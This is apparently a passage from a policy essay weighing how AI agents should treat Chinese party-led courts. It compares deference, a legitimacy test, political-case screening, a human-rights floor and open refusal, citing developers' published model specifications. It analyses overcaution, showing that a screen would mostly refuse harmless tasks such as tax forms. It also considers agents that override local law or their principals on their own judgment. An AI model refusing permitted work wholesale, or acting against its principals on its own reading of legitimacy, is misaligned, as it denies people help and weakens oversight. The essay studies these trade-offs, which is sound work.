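Foreign courts roughly follow this approach by enforcing Chinese debt judgments but examining extradition requests more closely. As a rule for AI agents, it is a constructed position. It is appealing because it matches the evidence that Chinese courts mostly apply published law when nobody powerful has an interest in the dispute.

But the Party decides which disputes are routine, and it can change its mind. An agent can't rely on legal category alone, since a contract dispute becomes political once a Party committee cares who wins. The agent could instead look for warning signs, such as a litigant that is the state or a favoured company, a possible prison sentence, or harm that no one could undo later. The Amsterdam judges in the Yukos case reasoned similarly when they inferred partiality from the state's interest in the outcome.

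Even a good screen would wrongly flag many ordinary tasks, because political tasks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a thousand is political, and the agent catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of ordinary tasks. In a million tasks, it would catch 950 political ones, miss 50 and flag 19,980 ordinary ones. About 21 of every 22 flagged tasks would be harmless. If the agent refused all of them, it would mainly be refusing people who need help with things like tax forms and tenancy disputes.

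Developers could reduce this drawback by making the agent respond to a flag with a question or a warning, and refuse only when the task would help the state detain someone. They would also have to decide how far the agent should go when it doesn't defer. Helping a critic publish is a bigger step than refusing to draft a charge against her, because it may break local law and put her in prison.

### Keep a human-rights floor

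Under a human-rights floor, the agent follows local law, whatever its source, unless the law would require it to take part in a serious violation of international human rights. Kolt and colleagues cite several earlier papers that explore the idea. It has an advantage over a developer's own ethics because governments wrote and adopted the standards. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with eight abstentions and no votes against.

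The advantage varies with the right. China has ratified the UN Convention against Torture and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. It signed the covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. An agent that refused to help with torture in China could therefore cite a treaty the government has accepted, while one that protected political speech there could cite only weaker commitments. Vietnam and Laos have joined both covenants, so an agent protecting political speech would have a stronger treaty basis in those countries, although ruling parties lead their courts too.

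The human-rights floor helps in the case of the county that refused the villagers a hearing. The UN committee that monitors the economic covenant reads the covenant's right to housing as requiring genuine consultation before an eviction. On that reading, the demolition orders fall below a minimum that China has accepted, even if a Chinese court would excuse the missing hearing. The floor doesn't help the supplier in the debt case, because an unpaid invoice isn't a human-rights violation.

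Human rights also have to be interpreted. The civil covenant lets governments restrict speech by law where this is necessary to protect national security or public order, and Chinese officials would say that their speech offences meet that test. Developers can avoid the dispute by setting a low floor that covers only abuses such as torture and slavery. But few developers would knowingly help with those anyway, and a low floor would not protect the resident who criticises an official. A higher floor would protect her but lose the broad agreement that made human rights attractive. Kolt and colleagues also see difficulties in building international law into AI systems, since its rules, like most law, were made with human institutions in mind.

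A developer could set a high floor for tasks that harm other people, so that the agent refuses to unmask a journalist. It could make the agent more cautious about breaking local law to help a user exercise a right, because the user bears the risk and the agent may not know enough about her circumstances to judge it.

### Decline openly, or stay out

An agent that declines openly claims the least authority of the five. It withholds its own work and says so, without declaring the court wrong, deceiving the police or warning their target. Whoever gave the order can still find a person to carry it out. This too is a constructed position for party-led courts, but it has a precedent in another setting. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI in ambiguous constitutional crises could obey its best reading of the law or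 "simply default to sitting them out", leaving the matter to human soldiers.

Companies can also stay out of a country. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in March 2010 and sent users to its Hong Kong site, which people on the mainland often couldn't reach. This meant Google no longer had to apply the censors' list, but it left its former users with one fewer search engine.

That loss is the main objection to staying out. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether governments should "just say no" to AI agents. They take no firm position but give reasons for doubt. Citizens would lose better public services, and governments may need trustworthy AI to supervise untrustworthy AI. Governments may also face pressure from less scrupulous foreign rivals. Similar reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to enter China. If it stays out, the student in Wuhan will use a domestic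 chatbot that has passed the state's tests. A developer can reply that it is responsible for what its own product does, not for everything its competitors do. That reply is a better reason to refuse particular tasks than to stay out, because the student benefits from a mathematics tutor even if it won't discuss Liu Xiaobo.

An agent that openly refuses every politically risky task also refuses to help the resident with her post, which to her looks the same as deference to the courts. It would be more defensible for the agent to refuse to help the state punish people, but to tell the resident her risk of prosecution and let her decide. A company with staff in the country might not dare to offer such an agent.

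### What developers have published

In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI promises users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products that it will be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, "especially when it could implicate people's fundamental human rights". It also promises that adapting a product to a place will not override its more important principles, except where needed to comply with the law. Local law can therefore prevail over most of what OpenAI calls its principles. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to make the same promises, but does not require them to.

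This amounts to following local law and disclosing it, without testing whether the law or the court deserves to be followed. Much depends on how the AI discloses it. A sentence in a policy document wouldn't help the student much, because she needs to know when she reads an answer that the law has shaped it.

OpenAI also doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes that as the company's own goal and directs models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Another of the company's stated aims is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which gives it a reason to comply with the government of any country where it does business.

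Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Kolt dates to 21 January 2026, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Claude is to consider whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether it remains subject to meaningful checks and whether they exercise it openly. It may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it may not use deception or sabotage to get its way. Kolt and colleagues note that Claude's original 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that the revised one doesn't.

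Party-led courts would have mixed results on Anthropic's three questions. China's leaders are open about leading the courts, and they follow the procedures in their own constitution and Party rules, but the Party as a whole has no outside check. Anthropic is mainly concerned with people who seize power or escape control, and it is unclear how Claude should treat a routine order from a government that has held power for decades. Anthropic's constitution is therefore closer to open refusal, and OpenAI's document is closer to following the local courts. Neither company ranks the world's legal systems in these documents.

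### Four tasks compared

Three invented cases and one modelled on the Yahoo case show where the answers differ. In the invented cases, the indebted company wants to withhold its payment, the county wants to send its demolition orders, and the resident wants to post her criticism. In the fourth, the state security police ask the agent that runs an email service who sent a Party document abroad. The table assumes that an agent deferring to a court forecasts the ruling the court would actually give, including the effect of any improper influences.

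| Answer | Withhold the payment | Send the demolition orders | Post the criticism | Identify the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the local courts | Withholds | Sends | Refuses | Complies |
| Defer only to legitimate systems | Pays | Refuses | Posts after a warning | Refuses |
| Separate ordinary cases from political ones | Withholds | Refuses | Posts after a warning, or refuses | Refuses |
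| Keep a human-rights floor | Withholds | Refuses | Posts after a warning, or refuses | Refuses |
| Decline openly | Withholds | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The legitimacy condition appears to do best, but the choice of cases makes it look better than it is, because each has a sympathetic victim whom a developer with sensible values would side with. Under that condition, an agent would rely on its own reading of the law and its developer's values in every task in China, including those where both were wrong. The debt case is easier to fix, because an agent that excluded officials' favours from its forecast would pay under any of the five answers.

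### Who judges a legal system

Kolt and colleagues ask who should have the authority to decide which country's law an AI follows, and list legislators, courts, developers and users. Any of these could also decide whether a country's courts deserve deference, but each has a drawback. Developers have commercial interests in large markets. Legislators in the developer's home country may judge foreign courts by diplomatic relations. The local courts would be judging themselves. Users would choose whatever suited them, so a company in debt would favor deference to its county court if that court protected it from creditors.

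Leaving the judgment to the model looks worse than any of these, because millions of conversations would depend on one model's opinion of a country's institutions, with no hearing or appeal. Human-rights treaty bodies and other international experts are better placed to judge, but they work slowly and mostly issue findings about particular practices. That narrow focus may be an advantage, since an agent can better decide which tasks to refuse from a finding that police use torture in detention centres than from a score for the whole legal system.

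A rule that AI should follow local courts unconditionally still requires someone to decide which institutions count as courts, and on what grounds. An agent told to follow Liberian law during the civil war, for example, would have needed to know whether the factions' judges still counted.

### Whether deference entrenches the ruling party

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse. They call this reliance on an imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. AI henchmen would remove that safeguard, and law-following AI is meant to provide a substitute.

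A law-following AI can refuse a leader's order only if the law forbids what the leader wants. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, where the ruling party led the courts and had not permitted the march. Police and troops were ready to stop them, but the local commanders held back, and the government fell within weeks. AI agents predicting how an East German court would rule would probably have judged the order to disperse the crowd legal.

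Law-following agents would also make government cheaper. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a state that can trust private agents to obey the law will need fewer police and have less reason to search and watch its citizens. People in China would get some of that benefit too, but the state would keep the savings and could spend them on watching critics.

How much law-following agents would strengthen the Party depends on the work they do. Millions of agents keeping company accounts according to Chinese law would strengthen it mainly by making the economy run better, as accountants already do. Agents that censored posts, selected suspects or drafted indictments would replace people whose reluctance to do that work has sometimes mattered. O'Keefe and colleagues most want AI to follow the law in government work, but in a party-state that is where obedience to the law protects people least from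 the leadership, though it would still stop a warden from forging a doctor's note.

Foreign developers have limited influence over this. China has its own capable models, and its government can require them to follow whatever rules it likes. An American company that refused would stay out of the work and might slow it slightly. Refusing would have more effect in countries without an AI industry, such as Laos or Cuba, where the government would have to get its agents from abroad.

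### The same test for democracies

A test for courts loses credibility if only a developer's political rivals fail it. A checklist of institutions can also pass courts that don't deserve deference. South Africa under apartheid had competitive elections, though almost only white people could vote, and its judges had secure tenure. An agent using a checklist that covered only rival parties and judges' tenure would have deferred to the country's highest court even in the detention cases of the 1960s.

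Questions about the task are harder to manipulate. A developer can ask of any country whether the state has an interest in the outcome, whether people in the same position ever win against it, and whether the agent's work could put someone in prison for peaceful speech. In China, an agent that applied these questions could still do most commercial work but would not draft a subversion charge. In a democracy, it would sometimes have to stop too, for instance when a government prosecutes a whistleblower under a secrecy law that allows no public interest defence. Some governments that regard their own courts as beyond suspicion would object, and a developer that gave in to them would struggle to explain why it had resisted the Chinese government.
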